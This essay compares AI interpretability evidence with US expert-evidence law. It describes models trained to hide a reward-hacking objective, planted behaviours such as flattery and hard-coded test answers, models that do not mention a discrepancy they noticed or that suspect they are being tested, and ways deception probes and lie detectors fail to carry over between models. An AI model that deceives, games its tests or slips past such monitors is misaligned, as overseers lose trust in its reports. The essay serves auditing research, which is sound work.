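Early researchers tried to work out what each neuron did, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to separate those concepts.

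In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped write the research that introduced superposition in image models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, in a different model and with cruder tools.

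The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final list of texts might count several jobs, but Cammarata sees one that branched out. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations.

Goodfire's companion paper has firmer numbers, though from a single model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the model's neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is probably easy to tell apart from passages that make a neuron fire. The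 researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim differs from Cammarata's, so the two projects support each other less than their conclusions suggest. For example, one of Shone and Dunlap's neurons pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. It contributes the same thing in two unrelated situations, so whether it has one function depends on whether the researcher looks at its inputs or its output.

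The first published check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each small piece of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, no person could read them all. The post did not test the 90% figure.

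The outcome may also matter less for probes and SAEs than it first appears. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in the neurons but does expect it in the residual stream, the running total x that the neurons add to. Many probes and SAEs read the residual stream, so if Linsefors is right, they would still have to deal with superposition even if the neurons were readable.

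This debate is only weeks old, so no claim about readable neurons is generally accepted yet. But it shows that a settled opinion can rest on little evidence. Cammarata writes that the standard example of superposition in image models was a single circuit, and knows of no other that fits. A regulator who polled the field in 2024 would have found broad agreement, but would not have learned how much of it came from the same few examples.

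### A method whose limits everyone concedes

The closest thing to a joint statement from the field is the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its 29 authors came from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, and from universities and non-profit groups. They agreed mostly about what was unfinished, and the review says the field's methods need conceptual and practical improvement before the field can deliver many of the hoped-for benefits. The review also synthesizes opinions that individual authors did not necessarily share in full. No survey appears to have asked interpretability researchers which methods they would accept as proof about a given model.

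Linear probes are a hard case for the acceptance factor because almost everyone in the field uses them, but almost everyone also concedes that they detect correlations and can fail on unfamiliar data. Suppose the car dealer's supplier writes that probing is a standard technique and that its probe found no deception. Probing is standard, but researchers accept it for purposes such as picking out transcripts for a person to read, and the Apollo team said its probes were not yet a robust defence. The field's agreement therefore supports the supplier if it uses the probe to find suspicious conversations, but counts against the supplier if it offers the absence of flags as proof of honesty.

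Counting every admitted limit against a method could penalise honesty and teach researchers to admit fewer. *Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post from Stanford, complains that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than anyone else in AI, and denies that their field is in worse shape. A decision-maker can avoid penalising honesty by using the admitted limits to decide what a method may be used for, and by being more suspicious when practitioners admit none, as some polygraph examiners do.

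A method may also be widely used only because researchers have nothing better. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, though Nanda's team continues to work on interpretability. Researchers can sensibly keep using an imperfect tool when the alternative is to look at nothing, but an auditor can usually conclude instead that the evidence does not support the claim.

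## Kumho Tire: interpretability as skilled judgment

Some experts rely more on trained judgment than on a published method. After *Daubert*, courts disagreed about whether its test applied to these experts, until the Supreme Court decided *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999).

### The tyre expert

In July 1993 a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan burst. The van overturned and one passenger died. The family sued the tyre's maker and distributor, relying heavily on testimony from Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked at Michelin for ten years.

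The tread had separated from the body of the tyre. Carlson reasoned that if misuse had not caused this, a defect probably had. By misuse he meant driving with the tyre underinflated or overloaded, which overheats it. He looked for four signs of misuse: extra wear at the edges of the tread, a groove where the tyre sits on the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks from the rim. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect.

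The tyre was five years old, bald in places, and had two badly repaired punctures. Carlson conceded that it showed all four signs to some degree but judged each too slight to count. He could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He formed his first opinion from photographs and did not inspect the tyre until the morning of his deposition.

The trial judge excluded the tire expert's testimony. An appeals court reversed because it thought Daubert covered only scientific evidence. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge and held that expert testimony of every kind must be reliable. Judges may use whichever Daubert factors are reasonable measures of reliability in the case. For example, they can ask how often a method based on experience has given wrong results. Even for a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, they can ask whether others in the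 field would accept the tester's method.

The Court accepted that experts can often recognise misuse by looking at and touching a tyre. It doubted whether Carlson could do so for this tyre, where his conclusion depended on very fine distinctions. It found no indication that anyone else used his two-sign rule.

The opinion also requires experts to show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work. Nobody had argued that Carlson would have blamed a defect on the same grounds in a report to Michelin. An auditor reading a system card can similarly ask whether the researchers would publish the same conclusion in a paper on the same evidence. If they would normally run an intervention first, they should also run one for the system card.

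The requirement to match a field's usual practice is only as strict as that practice. The Court partly addressed this by noting that general acceptance means little when a whole discipline is unreliable, as with astrology. Interpretability isn't unreliable in that way, but its researchers often skip basic checks, such as running a method on a model with random weights, so matching their usual practice may not be enough.

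### Measurement and judgment in interpretability

Most interpretability findings combine a measurement with a judgment about what it means.

| Task | What researchers measure | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a feature | Which texts activate it, and how strongly | What those texts have in common |
| Reporting a circuit | How much the output changes when they remove each component | Which components to include, and what the circuit does |
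| Finding suspicion of being tested | How many readings mention a test | Whether those mentions amount to suspicion |

Researchers can test a feature's name by using it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this test cannot distinguish a name that describes what the feature does from one that describes something that usually accompanies it. In the car dealer's conversations, "concealing information" and "customer asks about damage" might predict the same feature's activations equally well.

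### How natural language autoencoders work

The natural language autoencoders used in Anthropic's scored audit have a language model do the naming. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them from two modules, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description a few short passages long. The reconstructor uses only that description to estimate the original activation as ĥ.

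The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better estimate. The researchers report the result as a share of the variation in activations:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original and the estimate. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

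This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

The objective doesn't require true explanations either. Šekrst and Geld imagine an activation that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions these words but also includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, that claim could be false without lowering the score.

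Experiments support this concern. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on Qwen3-8B using questions with known answers, such as the period in which someone wrote a passage. Every score rose early in training, but the scores for historical period and mathematical reasoning later fell while reconstruction kept improving.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

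Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before anything in the user's message plausibly hinted at it. The team suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples.

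In another case, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method that traces which features contribute to an output supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, but it is a judgment, like Carlson's view that the marks on the tyre were too slight to matter.

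The tool may have contributed less to these discoveries than it seems. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the original paper, without the causes. For each behaviour, the correct cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Someone still had to find out which guess was right, and much of that checking relied on the training data and the tracing method.

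The explanations also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading for themes and confirming findings another way. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training reduced the errors, but rewarding them throughout training made the explanations vague.

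An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is missing where auditors need it most, as with hidden objectives.

### Deciding that a model suspects a test

Anthropic also used the tool to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested. For each transcript, the researchers generated explanations of the activations at 50 random points in the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing suspicion if an automated grader flagged any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

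That figure shows that the grader applied the researchers' idea of awareness consistently, but not that the idea was right. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format", a reference to a well-known coding test, as awareness and did not count "Indian chemistry exam format". But a model might recognise the style of a coding test without suspecting that anyone is testing it.

Counting a transcript as aware after a single flag also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, and the errors were independent, this rule would count about 39% of unaware transcripts as aware. But it counted only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions as aware, both about designing evaluations, so the false flag rate on that kind of text was probably much lower than 1%.

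The measure rose when Anthropic's researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparisons, not as an estimate of how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

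### Auditing games as proficiency tests

People who cannot fully explain a skill can still show that they have it by passing a test whose answers the examiner knows. In interpretability, the closest equivalent is an auditing game, in which people or AI agents look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four human teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. They first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Three of the four teams found the objective.

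Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the objective without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when agents could search only the data from the model's first stage of training, which included the documents about the invented study, searching worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. The researchers had changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change may have been fair, but a developer testing its own tool should let an outside examiner make that decision.

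*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. It made four versions of each, combining two ways to plant the behaviour with two ways to train the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent then made ten guesses and passed if any of them was right.

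| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The two best tools in the table do not read activations. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

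Part of the problem was the agents' skill. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agents after false leads. Stronger agents might use the same tools better.

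AuditBench has two important gaps as a proficiency test. Every model in it has a planted flaw, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. The auditor also gets ten guesses, while an expert in court normally has to defend one conclusion.

The planted flaws may not always be present either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only seven showed their stated behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance. Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem with models trained to lie.

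Success on planted flaws may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues collected such behaviours and found their causes by editing prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one answer. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of three interpretability tools, including a natural language autoencoder, than it did by reading the transcript alone.

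The researchers suggest that a planted flaw often shows up in the activations as an idea that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural error is usually in the prompt. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

### An auditor who is right 19 times in 20

Suppose an auditor correctly judges whether a model has hidden objectives 19 times in 20, but cannot explain how. Natural language autoencoders resemble this auditor, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence in their output.

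Kumho would leave the decision to the trial judge. Under the committee note to Rule 702, witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion, which this auditor can't do. But the Supreme Court also suggested asking how often such a method is wrong, and the auditor, unlike Carlson, can answer that. The law would probably allow the judge either to admit the testimony based on a good blind test or to exclude it.

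Either judge should ask how many models the auditor was tested on and how many of them had a hidden objective. If 19 of the 20 models had one, an auditor who accused every model would also score 19 out of 20. And if the record has only 20 cases, an auditor with that score could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 75%.

Caution is also warranted in a safety review because an auditor who does well on planted flaws may be picking up traces of the planting. Those traces would be absent from a model that developed an objective in ordinary training. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve sums by tapping a hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading the questioner's posture. If the auditor could explain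 the method, others could check whether it depended on traces of the planting.

The review should still follow up this auditor's warnings, since other people can then look for evidence they can explain. But it should not approve a launch on the grounds that the auditor found nothing, unless the auditor has also passed blind tests that include sound models and models with flaws nobody planted. Such tests would be hard to build, because someone would first have to establish by other means which models were sound.

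## The analytical gap: carrying results from one model to another

Predicting success with natural flaws from results on planted ones is extrapolation, and courts face the same difficulty with animal studies. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), in which an electrician blamed a chemical for his lung cancer and his experts relied partly on experiments with infant mice.

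### The electrician and the mice

Robert Joiner began working on electrical transformers for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973. He often had to put his hands and arms into the transformers' cooling fluid, which sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned. Joiner learned in 1991 that he had small-cell lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, and both his parents had smoked. He argued that PCBs had "promoted" the cancer, and that without them it would have developed many years later or not at all.

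In the mouse experiments, researchers injected massive, concentrated doses of PCBs into the stomachs or abdominal cavities of infant mice. The fluid Joiner touched generally contained no more than 500 parts per million of PCBs. The mice also developed a different type of cancer from his. No study had shown that PCBs cause cancer in adult mice, and one of Joiner's experts admitted that no study had shown this in any other species.

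The experts also cited four studies of people. Lung cancer deaths were higher than expected among former workers at an Italian factory, but the researchers saw no grounds for linking the deaths to exposure there. The increase at a Monsanto plant that made PCBs was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study found a significant increase among cable workers, but it concerned a type of mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. A Japanese study also found a significant increase, but its subjects had swallowed toxic rice oil and been exposed to many other possible carcinogens.

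The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, an appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that experts commonly extrapolate from data, but wrote that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit", or bare say-so. The judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered."

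Joiner's side had answered criticism of the mouse experiments by defending animal studies in general. Rehnquist replied that the issue was whether these particular studies supported the experts' opinions. That is a test of the inference rather than the method. Even if the mouse experiments had been flawless, the inference from them to Joiner would have been just as weak.

### Bridging premises

The same problem arises when a developer obtains an interpretability result on one model and cites it as evidence about another. The inference needs a bridging premise, a statement that the two models are alike in the relevant respect.

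| Inference | Bridging premise | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | Larger models represent the property in a way the same method can read | Results on models of many sizes, including some close to the target |
| Open model to closed | Nothing in the closed model's design or training upsets the method | The developer runs the public method on the closed model and publishes the scores |
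| Base model to fine-tuned | Further training left the relevant activations roughly where they were | The old probe works on labelled examples from the fine-tuned model |
| One version to the next | The changes between versions do not affect the property | A record of the changes, and the same test on both versions |
| One language or task to another | The method reads the property itself, not something peculiar to the original data | Tests on languages or tasks absent from the training data |

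The scope of the premise depends on what the developer reuses. Training a new probe with the old method assumes fairly little. Applying the old probe unchanged assumes that the same direction still has the same meaning, and keeping the old threshold also assumes that the scores have not shifted.

Experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger, show that a method for building probes can work on a new model even when a finished probe does not. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers built probes by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to general questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" This method worked on several base models. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that a finished probe carried over only between sleeper agents built on the same base model.

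### From small models to large

The broadest evidence on scale comes from Cooney and colleagues, who used their trivia questions to test the four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For every detector, balanced accuracy tended to rise with the model's score on a public index of capability. The rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the detector was always more accurate on the more capable model.

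This trend suggests that lie detectors don't work only on weak models, but it is a loose guide to how easy any one model is to catch. If both quantities are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.41 means that the more capable of two random models is easier to catch about 64% of the time. At 0.71, the figure is about 76%.

Cooney and colleagues also retrained the three trainable detectors for every model, so their result supports reusing the training methods on a new model but not reusing the trained probes. The result covers only lies that a prompt encouraged, and detectors did much better on those than on lies that models had learned in training.

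Other studies show that a single model can depart from a pattern. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared four probe designs for detecting falsehoods on nine models. On the larger models, the designs scored within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where two designs scored 0.98 and a linear probe scored 0.89. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), general honesty training made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly better at classifying its own false answers but did not help a 32-billion-parameter one.

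An apparent trend with model size can also be an artefact. Deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models at first seemed to get worse as the models grew. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* traces this to the probes' narrow training data, since probes trained on more varied styles did well at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

### From open models to closed

There is much less evidence on closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic published work by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied malicious-request probes) on lie detection in a varied set of dishonest model organisms. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like Apollo's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in that work.

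The trend across the 31 open models makes it less likely that probes stop working as models become more capable, but it doesn't explain why they did poorly on Haiku. The cause could be something about that model or about the kinds of lies in the test, and a result on one model isn't enough to tell which. A developer with a closed model therefore has no good reason to assume that it resembles the 31 open models rather than Haiku.

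A developer can run the probe on its own model. Outsiders have to run it on a substitute, as *AgentDecept* did for Gemini. This relies on the strong assumption that the substitute's activations while it reads a lie resemble Gemini's while it writes one.

### From base models to their successors

Developers often fine-tune a base model into a chat model, or turn it into a reasoning model by training it on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation). Tsatsos tested whether probes that detect harmful requests still work after these changes. The training prompts paired harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that used the same words. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two models derived from that base.

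In all eight cases the probe separated safe from unsafe requests about as well as before. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction that best separated the two groups had rotated by 17° to 35°. Under simple assumptions, a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ should keep this share of the separation:

share kept = cos θ

For a rotation of 30°, the formula gives 87%. On the distilled models it predicted 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably into directions the probes ignore.

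A probe's old threshold can stop working even when its AUROC stays stable. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

Some kinds of information survive fine-tuning better than others. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models to predict answers that the chat versions normally refuse to give, such as their estimate of a country's average IQ. The probes often transferred well for countries but did significantly worse in some cases, especially for political figures and invented names.

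The evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is mixed too. Tsatsos cites work in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance, almost as much as an SAE trained on the chat version. On an early Gemma model, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A later study of several model families found that features from the base model stayed relevant but were active in different patterns, which the study calls "feature drift". A developer who reuses a feature's old label could therefore misinterpret the feature.

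High average similarity between two versions of a model gives little reassurance that a result from one holds for the other. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features tied to particular abilities. If a developer fine-tunes a model to change how it talks about damaged cars, the few features that shift may be the ones an auditor needs.

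The next version of a product may be a lightly adjusted copy or an entirely new model. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. For distilled models, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. A reader who knows only that version 5 has replaced version 4 cannot tell which case applies.

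### Properties of the prompt and properties of the model

A probe trained on one model can work even on an unrelated model if it detects a property of the prompt. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families. For each pair, they ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. For properties of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance. Moved probes for malicious instructions also worked on prompts translated into Turkish, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 when the model stayed the same.

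The results were worse for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and that of a simpler type fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is partly because different models gave in on different prompts, whereas a dangerous request is dangerous whichever model receives it. Deception, like sycophancy, is something a model does, so the sycophancy result is the better guide to deception probes, and Tsatsos's encouraging results may not apply to them.

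Alpman and Altun also found that more flexible methods of matching the two models' activations fitted the neutral sentences better but transferred the probes worse. This result, like the rotation angles in Tsatsos's experiments, suggests that general resemblance between models is a poor substitute for testing the probe itself.

A lie detector can fail on new kinds of lies even when the model stays the same. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in the training, but levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on denials of one ability helped to detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Superficial similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers'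 categories of lies did.

### Last year's probe on this year's model

Suppose the car dealer's supplier releases a new sales assistant and cites last year's validation of its deception probe. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Last year, the probe caught 95% of known lies by the old model and flagged 1% of its honest sales answers.
2. The supplier made the new model by training the old one further.
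3. **The gap:** the same probe, with the same threshold, works equally well on the new model.
4. The probe flagged none of 1,000 sales answers from the new model.
5. So the new model rarely lies to customers.

The supplier's report contains every line except the third. The second line makes the third more plausible, but the reader has only the supplier's word that the third follows from it.

In this example, the absence of flags is a warning that the probe's scores have probably shifted. If the probe still flagged 1% of honest answers, it should have flagged about ten of the 1,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of no flags would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

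A shift in scores can make a probe miss most lies without changing its AUROC. Suppose honest answers from the old model had an average score of 0 and lies an average of 4, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the honest answers and 95% of the lies. Suppose further training then lowers every score by 2. The AUROC is still 0.998, because the lies are as far from the honest answers as before. But at the old threshold, the probe catches only 37% of the lies and flags almost no honest answers.

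The supplier can correct this kind of shift by resetting the threshold using ordinary answers from the new model. It also needs known lies from the new model to check that the probe still separates them from honest answers. If those lies were told on instruction, they would close only the gap between the two versions.

### Ordinary gaps and gaps that are too wide

One objection is that all science extrapolates. Courts accept STRmix results from crime scenes based on laboratory tests. The Court in Joiner agreed that extrapolation is normal, and it did not specify how wide a gap may be.

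It is reasonable to require the proponent to have evidence for the bridging premise that could have come out the other way. Tsatsos's probes could have failed on the successors, so their success is a reason to reuse such probes in similar cases. Laken had no comparable evidence when he assumed that his brain scans would work on a man 13 years older than any of his subjects. The premise needs more support when a known difference could plausibly change the result, as with the dose given to the mice.

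How hard it is to check whether a result carries over should also count. Nobody could ethically have given people PCBs to settle Joiner's case, but a developer already has the new model and can usually repeat on it the test it ran on the old one. A developer that doesn't should have to explain why.

Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, thought the majority had been too quick to dismiss the studies one at a time. He agreed that each was unpersuasive alone, but Joiner's experts had weighed them together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses cancer risks. He thought an expert could reasonably have drawn an inference from the Italian and Monsanto studies combined with other data.

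Weak studies can strengthen each other, as Stevens argues, but only if they have different weaknesses. The Italian and Monsanto studies both concerned workers exposed to PCBs, so together they might show an increase that neither could establish alone. Adding more studies of mineral oil would not have helped. Similarly, the evidence that lie detection survives a change in capability is much stronger with 31 models than with one. But testing another hundred in the same way would provide no evidence about lies learned in training.

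## Admissibility and weight: whether to exclude weak evidence or discount it

In Joiner, Justice Stevens and the majority disagreed partly about whether the weakness of evidence is a question of admissibility, which the judge decides, or of weight, which the jury decides. A judge who wrongly leaves the question to the jury lets in evidence that nobody has screened, while one who wrongly excludes the evidence takes over the jury's job.

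The federal rules set two standards for a judge's preliminary decisions. Under Rule 104(a), which covers expert testimony, the proponent must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. Under Rule 104(b), which covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that fact. If a judge thinks a method has a 40% chance of being reliable but accepts that a reasonable jury could put the chance above 50%, the evidence fails the first standard but passes the second.

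### Why the rule changed in 2023

The Supreme Court adopted the more-likely-than-not standard for Rule 104(a) in 1987, and Daubert applied it to experts, but Rule 702 did not mention it. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight. For example, if a party objected that an expert had too little data, the judge would reply that the party could raise this in cross-examination. But Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether the data are sufficient.

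The 2023 amendment therefore added the standard to the text of Rule 702, and the official note called such rulings incorrect. The note still leaves much to the jury. For example, once a judge finds that an expert probably has enough data, not having read every existing study affects only the weight of the expert's opinion. In May 2026, Furman's committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on adding the same standard to Rule 104(a), where it would apply to preliminary facts generally.

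### Shaky evidence in court

Daubert also contains the best-known argument for letting juries weigh doubtful evidence. The Court thought it too pessimistic to fear that dropping the general acceptance test would expose juries to absurd pseudoscience. It said that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions were the usual ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", and that a judge could still end a case if the admitted evidence was too weak to support a verdict. This passage applies only to evidence that has already passed the judge's screening, though lawyers sometimes quote it as if it allowed any expert to testify.

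United States v. Bonds (1993) shows how much doubt can remain after that screening. The FBI matched blood from a shooting victim's van to John Bonds and estimated that about one white person in 35,000 would match by chance. Defence experts attacked the laboratory's quality control and its statistics. The Sixth Circuit was troubled that the FBI had no adequate error rate and had not given its analysts external blind tests, but it upheld the decision to admit the evidence and treated the dispute over the accuracy of the results as one for the jury.

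Nineteen years after Bonds, the same court upheld the exclusion of Semrau's brain scan, although neither DNA typing nor brain-scan lie detection had a good error rate when the court considered it. One difference is that scientists broadly accepted that DNA could identify people and argued about how well the FBI had done it, whereas nobody knew whether brain scans could detect real-world lies. The later success of DNA typing gives Bonds only limited support, because courts also admitted bite-mark comparison early, and that method has since contributed to wrongful convictions.

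Five years after Bonds, in United States v. Scheffer, the Supreme Court upheld a military rule that banned all polygraph evidence. Edward Scheffer, an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine, wanted to show that he had passed a polygraph when he denied using drugs. Justice Thomas was more worried about jurors than the Bonds court had been. He wrote that they might give too much weight to an expert whose opinion came with an "aura of infallibility". Only three other justices joined that part of the opinion, and Justice Stevens, in dissent, cited research suggesting that jurors do not trust polygraphs blindly.

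One experiment gives some support both to excluding weak evidence and to discounting it. In 2011 David McCabe, Alan Castel and Matthew Rhodes asked mock jurors to read a summary of a criminal trial. More of them voted to convict when the defendant had failed an fMRI lie test than when the failed test was a polygraph. But when the summary included a cross-examination that questioned the scan's validity, the conviction rate fell to about what it was with no lie test. To get the same benefit in a real trial, a defendant would need a lawyer who knew what to ask.

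### Proposed Rule 707

Furman's committee has spent three years considering a new rule for AI evidence, partly because nobody can cross-examine a computer program. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it may not apply when, for example, a police officer who knows nothing about facial recognition reports that the software found a match. The jury would then hear what amounts to an expert opinion that no judge has screened for reliability.

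The committee proposed Rule 707, which would extend Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated output if the same statement from a human would count as expert testimony. The Standing Committee, which supervises changes to the federal court rules, voted in June 2025 to publish a draft. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The Judicial Conference published the draft that August in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025), with comments due by 16 February 2026.

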